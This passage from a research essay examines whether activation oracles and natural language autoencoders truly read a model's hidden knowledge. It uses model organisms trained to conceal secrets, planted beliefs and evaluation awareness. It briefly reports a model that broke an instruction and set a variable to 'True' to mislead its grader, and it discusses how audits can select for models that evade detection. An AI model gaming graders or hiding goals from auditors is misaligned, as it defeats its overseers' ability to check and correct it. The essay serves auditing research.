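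However, auditing can easily turn into selection. Pan and colleagues turn their verbalizer's answers into a loss and use it to control the target model, for instance to reduce bias. Lowering this loss may make the model less biased, or it may only change the activations so that the verbalizer describes an unbiased model. The same thing can happen more slowly without such a loss. A developer who keeps retraining a model until the verbalizer stops reporting a hidden goal is selecting for models that don't get that report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check for unspoken awareness of being tested in future audits before release. How much selection this introduces will depend on what developers do after a bad result.

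### Three things a model can know

"What the model knows" may refer to facts about the world, the model's context or the model's own aims. Each has a different standard of truth, and a verbalizer could be reliable about one and useless about another.

The diamond's location and whether Paris is in Italy are both facts about the world. An honest answer about such facts gives the model's best estimate, which people can often compare with the facts themselves. ARC had this kind of knowledge in mind, and ELK is most useful where the model's estimate is better than the labeler's.

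Facts about context include who the user is, what instructions the model has received and whether the conversation is a test. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on models that earlier researchers had built to hide such facts. One kind of model had learned in fine-tuning to assume that the user was of a particular gender. It adapted its replies to that gender but denied knowing it when asked. Another received an instruction in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and followed the instruction without revealing it.

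Researchers who write a test know that it is a test, but not whether the model has recognized it as one. A verbalizer that recovers the text and recognizes a familiar exam format may correctly conclude that the conversation is a test but wrongly report that the target model believes it is. Questions such as "Is this an evaluation?" encourage this error because they aren't about the model's beliefs. Asking "Does the model believe this is an evaluation?" prevents it only if the verbalizer treats the two questions differently.

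Aims are the least straightforward. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained called the variable a trick to mislead the grader. The macro and the variable are visible in the script, but the NLA added the motive. A suspicious reader of the script might have guessed the same motive, so even a correct description wouldn't show that the NLA read it from the activation.

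A model can also have an aim without knowing it. For example, a model rewarded in training for putting chocolate in recipes might do so without representing any reason. The audit of the altered Haiku 3.5 accounts for this distinction. It succeeds only if it establishes that the model knows its habits exploit known flaws in reward models, so listing the habits is not enough. ARC's main sign of knowledge requires a feature of the computation that tracks what is known. If an aim is merely built into the way the network responds, there may be no such feature, and so nothing for a direct translator to translate. In that case, an honest verbalizer could not report the aim, and the auditor would have to discover it from the model's behavior.

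### Four ways of answering without translating

The main bad reporter ARC considers is the human simulator. Human simulation is one of at least four ways a verbalizer can produce a plausible answer without translating what the target model knows.

A verbalizer can recover the text and then draw the conclusion the labeler would. The LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the example of a reasoning model that is about to abandon a line of argument. The oracle's output describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic. If the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before that point, the oracle may only have recovered them and drawn the conclusion any reader would. Li and colleagues have measured how far recovered text alone can support correct answers.

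A verbalizer can also guess from the wording of the question and ignore the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an oracle asked whether the target model represents the user as Russian can give a plausible answer from the question alone. They saw similar behavior in oracles they trained, one of which invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names for a query that involved bypassing electronic locks. They suspect that an oracle can confabulate from cues in the question, and asking why the assistant did something presupposes that a reason exists.

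Researchers can remove some effects of wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks its question with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders and averages the results, since an oracle may favor the word it read last. Averaging doesn't remove the broader hint that evaluation is worth asking about. An NLA gets no such hint because its prompt is always the same, though it may still repeat phrases that were common in its warm start.

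A verbalizer's answer may also come from its own weights. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a text about someone called Alice and a question about her country of origin. The verbalizer may recover the name from the activation and then give the country it associates with Alice, regardless of what the target model associates with her. This resembles text inversion, but the verbalizer draws its own conclusion, possibly from facts that the labeler does not know. The LessWrong post describes the problem in an experiment with Qwen3, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss certain political topics or lies about them. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen3 and so had learned the same facts. When it said that Qwen3 was hiding information about organ harvesting, it might have read this from the activations or already known about the subject.

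Finally, a verbalizer can repeat what the target model would say. Asked about the user's gender, it would read from the activation that the target is about to deny having the information, and report that the target does not have it. ARC's predictor offers no close parallel, because it outputs footage and makes no claims. Unlike guessing or text inversion, repetition uses real information about the target model, namely the reply it is about to give, so showing only that the verbalizer's answers depend on the activation cannot rule it out. Oracles are even trained on a related task, predicting the tokens that follow an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that NLAs will do better, because reconstruction rewards them for encoding the activation comprehensively, including information the target would leave out of its reply.

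Li and colleagues use the concept of *privileged information*, which is information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Repeating the target's spoken answer never conveys privileged information, but a direct translator often conveys none either. If the target model knows that Paris is in France and would say so when asked, an honest report of this knowledge contains nothing privileged. Privileged information is good evidence that a verbalizer reads more than the text, but it should not define honesty, since most of what an honest verbalizer reports about an honest model would lack it.

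### Two models that read the same text

A thought experiment separates these ways of answering. Two target models, one ordinary and one retrained, read the sentence "The museum's Vermeer has hung in the east gallery since 1962." The painting is genuine, and the ordinary model believes that it is. The retrained model is a copy of the ordinary one that researchers fine-tuned on invented articles in which experts expose the painting as a forgery, until it believed them. They also trained it to call the painting genuine whenever anyone asks. A verbalizer receives one model's activation at the last token of the sentence, along with the question "Does the model believe that the painting is genuine?"

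The two models receive the same text and question and would give the same replies, differing only in their hidden belief. We assume for now that the activation contains this belief.

| How the verbalizer answers | Answer for the ordinary model | Answer for the retrained model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | Yes | No | The two activations contain different beliefs |
| Text inversion and the labeler's inference | Yes | Yes | A labeler who reads the sentence sees no sign of a forgery |
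| Guessing from the question | Yes | Yes | The wording is the same, and "yes" is the likelier answer |
| Own weights, as a copy of the ordinary model | Yes | Yes | The verbalizer itself takes the painting to be genuine |
| Own weights, as a copy of the retrained model | No | No | The verbalizer itself takes the painting to be a forgery |
| Repeating what the target would say | Yes | Yes | Both models would call the painting genuine |

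Only direct translation gives correct answers about both models. Almost every method gives correct answers about the ordinary one, so correct answers about models with nothing to hide, however many there are, can't show whether a verbalizer is translating directly. The row for a copy of the retrained model assumes that training the copy as a verbalizer has removed its tendency to conceal. That verbalizer correctly reports the retrained model's hidden belief and is wrong only about the ordinary model.

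A different question can produce the same illusion. If an auditor asks "Is the model hiding its belief that the painting is a forgery?", a verbalizer that guesses from the wording may well answer "yes" for both models. To an auditor who tested only the retrained model, this would look like a successful audit.

Karvonen and colleagues come close to this arrangement when they use an oracle trained on the original model to examine a fine-tuned copy. The oracle was never trained on the secret that researchers put into the copy, so it can't retrieve the secret from its own weights. In one experiment, they give the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. Much of what comes from the text should cancel out, and what remains should reflect the fine-tuning.

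Li and colleagues propose a related test. Researchers would collect inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers on their own. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, that suggests it is using the target's knowledge. The test seems good at exposing a verbalizer that relies on its own weights. It is weaker against repetition, because a verbalizer that reads off the target's intended reply would also change its answer. The thought experiment can distinguish repetition from translation because the retrained model was trained to conceal the forgery. If that model disclosed the forgery, repeating its reply would give "no", the same answer as translation.

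### Cases that remain ambiguous

Even answers of "yes" for the ordinary model and "no" for the retrained one would not prove translation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model, each to hide one of five words. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the hidden word from the activations. The probes were almost always right, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the word. But Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the probes may have learned to recognize the copy rather than the word, because activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data.

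A verbalizer might likewise detect that someone has altered the model and guess from the question what the alteration was. Researchers could help detect this by training a third target model to hide a different belief, such as that the museum plans to sell the painting. A direct translator would still answer "yes" when asked whether this model believes the painting is genuine, while a verbalizer that only detects alteration might answer "no".

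Conversely, a "yes" for the retrained model is not always dishonest. The sentence about the east gallery may not activate the model's knowledge of the forgery, so the last activation might contain no trace of it. The honest answer would then be that the activation does not settle the question, but oracles get little practice in giving that answer. The verbalizer may also leave out a belief that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on activations from a model with a hidden word often failed to name that word, even though a probe could still detect it inside the oracle. Both failures look the same in the verbalizer's output, so telling them apart requires another instrument, such as a probe.

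It may also be unclear whether the retrained model has the belief at all. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on biographies of fictional people. The models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. If the forgery belief were like this, the model could write fluently about the forged Vermeer but be unable to say whether the painting was genuine. Neither "yes" nor "no" would describe its state well. ARC would set this aside as a border case, but planted beliefs, which are the easiest for researchers to test, may often be like this.

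A model that conceals a belief may also have to represent what it says instead. The retrained model needs some representation of the painting as genuine to call it genuine on request. Its activation could therefore contain both accounts, and a verbalizer that reported the painting as genuine would be translating something that is in the activation. To be honest, the verbalizer would have to recognize which account the model relies on when it has no reason to pretend. The thought experiment stipulates which account that is, but with a real model someone would have to find out, for example by changing one representation and seeing which of the model's decisions change.

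The last ambiguity is in the question, which can be about the painting or about the model's belief. If the auditor asks only "Is the painting genuine?", the honest report of the retrained model's belief is "no", which is false, while the human simulator's "yes" is true. Grading the answers against the facts therefore favors the simulator, although its answer reveals nothing about the model. ARC is mainly concerned with the opposite case, where the model knows better than the labeler and an honest report is also more accurate. The question "Is this statement true?", which is used in training oracles, has the same ambiguity.

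## Experiments that separate reading activations from guessing

As in the museum example, an experiment can distinguish direct translation from text inversion only when the two give different answers, so the right answer must be something nobody could infer from the visible text. The researcher still has to know that answer, which is why most of the informative experiments use model organisms.

### Controls

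A verbalizer's score means little without something to compare it with. Four comparisons cover most of the ways to answer without translating:

- An ordinary language model receives the text and the question but no activations. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the task doesn't show that the verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.
- The verbalizer receives the question alone, without activations. Its score then reflects only the wording of the question and what the verbalizer already knows.
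- The verbalizer receives activations from a different text or a different model. If its answers hardly change, they don't depend on the activations it is supposed to describe.
- The verbalizer comes from a model that never learned the planted fact, so the answer can't come from its own weights.

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues ask that future evaluations include, as standard checks, a run without activations and tasks on which text inversion can't help. A verbalizer that repeats what the target model is about to say would still pass all four comparisons, so a full test also needs a target model that withholds what it knows.

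The text-only comparison is harder to interpret when the ordinary model is a copy of the target. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that such a copy computes the same activations when it reads the text. They once trained a text-only copy on the same task as their oracle, and it did about as well, though they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. A tie would mean the oracle is no better than a copy of the target for monitoring that target. The oracle might still be reading the activations, and it could still be useful for auditing a model that someone has altered.

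### Questions that the text already answers

Li and colleagues ran the text-only comparison on a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. Each item has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar, and the verbalizer has to supply the object. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each as both target and verbalizer. Verbalizers trained on LatentQA were right 64 percent of the time with Llama and 61 percent with Ministral. The ordinary models, given only the text, were right 64 percent of the time with Llama and 68 percent with Ministral.

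They also tested whether activations preserve enough of a text to reconstruct it. They trained a separate Llama model on 8.8 million passages to do this, then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model that never saw the activations. When the reconstructions used activations from every token at layer 15, the ordinary model answered 82 percent of the currency questions correctly, compared with 78 percent for the verbalizer reading the same layer. The verbalizer did better on questions about which sport an athlete plays, with 83 percent compared with 76 percent. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate.

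Text inversion could therefore produce most of the verbalizer's score. But the benchmark can't show whether the verbalizer uses inversion or direct translation, because both would produce the answer "dollar".

One remedy is to test a model that gives false answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* did this in 2023 with models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could often recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model's reply was wrong. Because a linear probe can't do arithmetic, this is good evidence that it read the answer from the activations. A verbalizer, however, could recover an addition problem from the activations and solve it without using the target model's knowledge. Testing a verbalizer therefore requires facts that it couldn't already know or work out by itself.

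### Facts that only the target model has learned

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. The dataset describes fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then asked about a person's attributes, using a verbalizer that had not been trained on this material.

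The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they made up both the people and the attributes, so that even the possible answers were new. The LatentQA-trained verbalizer for Llama had an average accuracy across the six attributes of about 33 percent on the original version, less than 4 percent on the shuffled one and zero on the third. On the shuffled version, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, which shows that it had mostly been guessing from names.

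Li and colleagues then taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A direct translator should score zero, since the target doesn't know the facts. The LatentQA-trained verbalizer scored between 12 percent, on country of origin, and 45 percent, on favorite food. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But the target didn't even know the list of possible answers, so the verbalizer must have supplied them from its own weights. This is the clearest demonstration so far of a verbalizer attributing its own knowledge to another model.

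Karvonen and colleagues got a better result on shuffled data with oracles that had more varied training. They made their own version of the dataset, with 100 people, and fine-tuned several models on it. Each oracle had trained only on activations from the model before fine-tuning, and the text it was tested on contained only "My name is" and a name. For the open models, accuracy was about 5 percent with an untrained copy as verbalizer and about 14 percent with the full oracle. Accuracy reached 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5, although the choice of training data made no clear difference there.

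Neither the text nor the oracles' weights contained these facts, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. Fourteen percent is low, but the ceiling may be low too, because the fine-tuned models' own knowledge was brittle and Li and colleagues' linear probes reached only about 25 percent on a related dataset. PersonaQA still can't separate translation from repetition, because the target model would usually name the favorite food if asked. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether oracles can extract knowledge that a model conceals.

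#### Verbalizers from other model families

A developer could separate the two models' knowledge more thoroughly by building the verbalizer from a different model family. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations and tested it on the benchmark of subjects and relations. It scored 0 to 20 percent on the six categories, while the Llama verbalizer scored 41 to 84 percent.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports more success. A single verbalizer based on Qwen3-4B recovered substantial information from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, although models were generally better at describing their own activations. The scores measure how closely the output matches a reference text, so they don't test for hidden knowledge.

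The advantage of a model's own copy has at least two possible explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes it to architecture, because a model's layers already work with its own representations, whereas another model first has to learn the mapping. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a copy may also do well because it knows the same facts and can fill in what it fails to read, so better scores from a copy are weak evidence that it translates activations better.

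### Secrets that the target model withholds

Models trained to keep a secret can also expose repetition. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on a set of such models that Cywiński and colleagues created in 2025. The set includes 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT for a guessing game called Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but has learned never to say it. Karvonen and colleagues ran the models on prompts that asked for the secret, gave the oracle the activations from every token of the prompt, and asked it for the word. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

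None of the shortcuts explains this well. The prompt doesn't contain the word, the oracle's training didn't include which word belonged to which model, and the target would not output it. Detecting that someone had altered the model wouldn't be enough to identify one word among thousands. Even at 21 percent, the result is good evidence that oracles sometimes read information that the target model does not reveal.

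A secret word is also about the simplest thing a verbalizer could translate. Training a model to hint at gold probably makes the concept of gold prominent in its activations, so the oracle only has to name it. To report that the model believes a painting is a forgery, the oracle has to connect several concepts correctly and distinguish what the model believes from what it merely represents.

The other two kinds of secret are less informative. Only two answers were likely when the target had learned to assume the user's gender. Oracles trained on LatentQA data alone reached 91 percent with the best training setting and 65 percent with the second best, so the score depended heavily on tuning. When the secret was an instruction encoded in base64, the full oracle reached 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that used internals. But the encoded instruction is in the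 prompt, and a verbalizer that recovered it could decode it itself.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for bad tendencies in six models they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations and asked it what was happening in the text. Another language model used the answer to write a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. The hypotheses received an average grade of 2 out of 5, about the same as for an earlier method designed for such comparisons. A grade of 2 means that the hypothesis identified the subject of the bad advice. For a higher grade, it also had to give some sign that the model was misaligned or that something was wrong with it. The oracle therefore helped reveal the subject of the training but,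 on average, not a propensity. Most of these models behaved normally outside that subject, so there may have been no broader propensity to find.

#### Later tests with secret words

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a stricter comparison using secret-word models, with four base models and three copies of each that hide different words. All three copies read the same user message in the same chat format, so the visible text up to that point is identical. An NLA trained only on the base model named the right word at 12 to 25 percent of these positions. Inverting the text would produce the same description for all three copies, so it can't explain a word that appears in only one copy's description. The comparison still needs the false-alarm rate, since a verbalizer that often mentions the moon will sometimes match the hidden word by chance.

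*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead used the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved recovery even for models left out of that training.

A verbalizer may fail to name a word because of its own training. Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles missed the secret word of the model they were trained on but could still report other models' words. An oracle trained on the original model usually did better. The experiments used only one model with 8 billion parameters, so the problem may not be general, but they show that giving a verbalizer more exposure to the audited model can make it less informative about what the auditor wants to know.

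Results with planted secrets may also depend on how researchers planted them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can examine a model organism. The paper also includes a useful control for open-ended descriptions, which a lenient judge can easily mark as hits. Each judge looks for one planted behavior, and the researchers also have it grade descriptions of models with different behaviors. The hit rate on those descriptions estimates how often a judge marks a hit by accident.

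### The same words in different contexts

Researchers can also vary a single model's context while keeping the tokens at the tested position the same. The verbalizer then has to detect the change this causes in the activations at those tokens.

Jakkli and colleagues used this approach with the released oracles for the open model Qwen3, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version. They gave the target model complete and incomplete versions of the same problem. One incomplete version, for example, left out the dimensions of a swimming pool. They picked neutral phrases that occurred in the model's reasoning on both versions and asked the oracle whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

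In another task, the target model solved arithmetic problems without writing its reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the result before the reply began. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem. The third task used questions where a hint about the user's preference changed the target's answer but was never mentioned in its written reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues report that the oracle could not reliably distinguish these replies from ordinary ones. They conclude that oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks where text inversion couldn't help.

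Some of these failures may come from the target model. Bauer and colleagues adapted the missing-information task for their own benchmark and describe it as one where the model lacks information but doesn't recognize the gap. If so, the target doesn't believe anything is missing, and an honest reporter should not claim that it does. The activations before the reply may also not yet contain the result of the arithmetic. If a probe found the result in those activations, that would show the oracle had missed it.

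Bauer and colleagues dispute the result on user preferences more directly. They found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so their accuracy can look like chance even when the activations affect the answer. A better measure compares how strongly the oracle favors "yes" across inputs. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a similar task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The bias toward "no" probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Jakkli and colleagues also computed an AUC for their task and got only 0.60. Even an AUC of 0.83 would not prove translation, since the activations may preserve the user's hint and a verbalizer could infer the hint's influence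 from that.

#### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often abandon a line of argument partway through, and the reason may not be obvious from the text just before that point. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle for the reason in a large set of such cases. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific. About 5 percent remained after they removed answers that an ordinary language model could also give from the preceding text.

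They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the target model changed course for a different reason, while the tokens that supplied the activations stayed the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. For example, when one edit replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit, the oracle's answer changed to match, but the nearby text contained the words "units digit". The oracle was responding to the activations in these cases, but it was probably reading the nearby text from them.

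Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle for Qwen3-8B answered this kind of question better when given more activations. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last activation, and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score is slightly higher than Qwen3-8B's own when given the full text and the same question. This is modest evidence that oracles can provide information beyond what can be inferred from the text, although a longer run of activations also makes text inversion easier.

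Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, AObench, includes a test that gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Changes to the training data, layers and strength of the inserted activations substantially improved the score on this test and raised the overall benchmark score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Oracles they trained narrowly on particular tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

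The oracles did better at detecting an artificial change. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector associated with pirates to the target model's activations. At low strength, the output looked normal to a language model that read it, so text inversion would not have revealed the change, but the oracle detected it. As with the secret words, the oracle only had to detect an active concept, not report a belief.

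#### An answer before the reasoning

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested whether an oracle could detect a decision that the target model had not yet expressed. Jo asked the target, Qwen3-8B, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo took activations from just before the recommendation in 22 of these runs and asked the oracle whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of them. When asked the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" in 4 of 23 cases.

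The unrelated prompts show that the oracle's answer depends on the activations. Jo also found that the oracle often said "walk" when the activations came from words about driving, so it wasn't just copying nearby words. However, the target went on to recommend driving in six of the 22 runs, and the oracle said "walk" in five of those six. Jo suggests that the target starts out inclined to recommend walking and sometimes overrides this after longer reasoning.

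But the oracle began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, which almost always answers this question with "walk". The oracle could have recovered the question from the activations and given its own mistaken answer. That would explain the result equally well, including the runs that ended in "drive". Unrelated prompts can't rule out this explanation, but giving the oracle the question as text, without activations, would help do so. Jo presents the findings as preliminary, and one question with so few runs can't support much stronger conclusions.

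#### A label for each prompt

Unlike a secret word that stays the same in every conversation, many beliefs that interest auditors are present only in some. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognizes an evaluation, without saying so in words. The sign gives researchers a label for each prompt. The researchers gave activations from before the sign appeared to an oracle built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. They also tried ten linear probes and 22 readouts from another interpretability tool, the Jacobian Lens. None of these methods recovered the label reliably, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues such as the format of test questions.

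The label is imperfect. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94 percent of replies on a set of harmful requests, up from 5 percent. On a test of harmful behavior by AI agents, the same statement produced the sign in only 6 percent of replies. The model had been told it was being evaluated, so the missing signs there probably reflect a failure to follow the rule more than a lack of awareness. This weakens the test but doesn't account for the tools' poor results, because they were also tested on many cases where the sign did follow the cues.

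### Wording and confidence

A verbalizer that reads a fact from an activation should give similar answers to differently worded versions of a question, but oracles often don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In one task, the question could be why the assistant gave an answer or whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second version suggests a possible reason, which helps an oracle that guesses. Some oracles trained heavily to reproduce earlier tokens tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

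Jo measured a larger effect. As a basic check, he gave the oracle activations that included the word "walk" in the target's own recommendation. With the same activations each time, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and 11 when asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". A negative result with one wording may therefore be due to the question, so an auditor needs to confirm that the same wording works in a case with a known answer. However, an oracle offered two choices will pick one even when the activation contains neither.

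Many answers are also too vague to test. Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 oracle responses about reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and a language model judged about half of them vague or generic. A description such as "the model is uncertain about the calculation" fits so many situations that it is rarely wrong.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate which of an oracle's answers an auditor can trust. They used the secret-word task and four oracles with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal on any of the four. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the most accurate answers and the best separation of right answers from wrong ones. When the oracle answered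 freely, agreement among twenty samples was the best calibrated measure.

Bauer and colleagues also filtered answers by agreement on this task. Their oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time overall. It was right 94.3 percent of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, but only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold. Filtering by agreement removes inventions that vary between samples. It would not remove a stereotype about a name or a mistake that the verbalizer shares with the target model, because the verbalizer would repeat those every time.

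## Whether training on labelled answers favors honest translation

Activation oracles sometimes name a secret word that the target model withholds, but they often miss other things it represents. Their training may partly explain this. Developers train a verbalizer to reproduce a labeler's answers in LatentQA, in activation oracle training and in the warm start of an NLA. The resulting reporter depends on how well each candidate reproduces those answers and how easily training can reach it from the verbalizer's starting point.

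### The argument from label errors

A short argument concludes that such training favors the human simulator:

1. The labeler works out each answer from the text the target model read, or from an instruction or dataset label that goes with the text, without examining the activation.
2. On some training items, the target model's belief differs from that answer.
3. On those items, a verbalizer that reports the belief has a higher loss than one that gives the labeler's answer.
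4. The activations preserve enough of the text for a verbalizer to work out the labeler's answer.
5. Training tends toward the verbalizer with the lower loss.
6. Therefore, training favors a verbalizer that simulates the labeler over one that translates.

This extends ARC's remark that a labeler's mistakes favor the simulator. In the SmartVault, a label is mistaken if it is wrong about the diamond, but a label used to train a verbalizer can be right about the world and still be wrong about the target model. Suppose a dataset contains a true but obscure sentence about a river, and the target model takes the sentence to be false. The label for "Is this statement true?" is "yes". A verbalizer that honestly reports the target's view answers "no", and training penalizes it. Christiano and colleagues mention in passing the same effect in their setting, where a labeler sometimes knows about something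 that fooled the predictor and the direct translator is penalized for answering honestly.

Instructions create a similar gap because the target model in Pan and colleagues' work did not always follow them. Having o1-preview write the completions did not change this. When given an instruction to boast, the target may be disposed not to follow it, but the label still describes an assistant that boasts.

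Context prediction, the largest part of oracle training, is a partial exception. The oracle predicts the tokens that follow an activation, and its loss depends on the probabilities it assigns to them. The target's own probabilities for those tokens are about as good as any the oracle could extract from the activation, so an oracle that reported all of them would do nearly as well as it could. An oracle that reported only the token the target rated most likely would often be marked wrong.

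### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the target's belief differs from the label on 10 of them. One verbalizer is a perfect direct translator and another is a perfect human simulator. Each gives every answer with a probability of 0.99. The loss on an item is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verbalizer assigns to the label. An answer that agrees with the label therefore costs −ln 0.99, or about 0.010, and an answer that contradicts it costs −ln 0.01, or about 4.605. The mean losses are:

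- direct translator: (990 × 0.01005 + 10 × 4.605) / 1,000 ≈ 0.056
- human simulator: (1,000 × 0.01005) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010

The simulator's loss is less than a fifth of the translator's, although the two disagree on only one item in a hundred. More generally, if the belief differs from the label on a fraction ε of the items and both verbalizers answer with confidence c, the translator's mean loss is higher by

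ε · ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here that is 0.01 × ln 99, or about 0.046.

The translator can't close the gap by becoming less confident on every item, because it agrees with 99 percent of the labels and 0.99 is already the best single confidence for it to use. At that level, the pressure from the 10 errors to lower its confidence exactly balances the pressure from the other 990 items to raise it. The simulator can still improve by raising its confidence to 0.999, which reduces its loss to 0.001, while the same change would increase the translator's loss to 0.070. Training can reduce the translator's loss further only by using something that distinguishes the 10 items from the rest, and the text does distinguish them.

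Confidence in this example is the probability the verbalizer assigns to an answer, which may differ from the confidence it expresses in words. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp cite earlier work in which large models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options. A translator trained on these items might therefore end up with a confidence near 0.99.

Suppose both verbalizers are tested on 200 new items, and on every item the target's belief differs from what the text suggests. The translator reports the belief on all 200 and the simulator on none. Scored against the beliefs, the translator has a mean loss of 0.010 and the simulator has 4.605. If the developer instead derives the test labels from the text, as in training, the two losses are swapped and the simulator matches every label. In an ordinary held-out test labelled the same way, with 1 percent of such items, the translator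 would score 99 percent accuracy and the simulator 100 percent, so a developer choosing by accuracy would choose the simulator.

### How much the errors matter

One response is to find the 10 items and remove them. Christiano and colleagues set labelers' mistakes aside partly because they see many plausible ways to get the training set's error rate down to zero. ARC's labelers can stick to situations they fully understand, but a verbalizer's labeler can fully understand the text and still be wrong about the target model. The developer could ask the target each question and drop the item if its reply contradicts the label. This would catch labels that conflict with beliefs the target is willing to state, but not with those it conceals. Even perfect filtering would only remove the simulator's advantage, because it would bring the translator's loss down to 0.010, the same as the simulator's.

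A better objection is that models don't fit every error in their training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) reviews the evidence for this. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. When Burns et al. (2023) trained strong models on a weaker model's answers, the strong models avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. If "report what the target believes" is a simple rule for the verbalizer and fits 990 labels, the verbalizer may learn that rule and treat the remaining 10 labels as noise.

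But Burns and colleagues' strong models copied other mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect models to copy systematic errors in particular, because learning one simple habit then removes a lot of loss. The label errors in the argument are systematic in this way. A model would have to learn ten separate exceptions to reproduce ten random typing mistakes, but it could reproduce all ten label errors by learning to answer from the text. So the objection succeeds only if translation is considerably simpler for the verbalizer than simulation.

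The activations may also preserve too little of the text. Suppose the simulator recovers the text so badly that it gets the label wrong on 30 of the 1,000 items. At the same confidence, its mean loss would be about 0.148, much higher than the translator's. The two losses are equal when the simulator gets labels wrong as often as the target departs from them. If the target rarely departs from the labels, the simulator has to recover the text very reliably to achieve the lower loss, and recovery from a single activation is much less reliable than from a whole sequence. Which activations a developer lets the verbalizer read may therefore matter as much as the quality of the labels.

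#### A concept that never appears in the labels

Bersia and Gaintseva came closest to testing the argument, though that was not their aim. They trained several oracles on the same questions and answers and changed only the model that supplied the activations. Some of these models had learned to hide a word, such as "leaf" or "moon". The word affected the activations throughout the oracles' training, but the standard answers did not reflect it, so an oracle that mentioned it would normally have scored lower.

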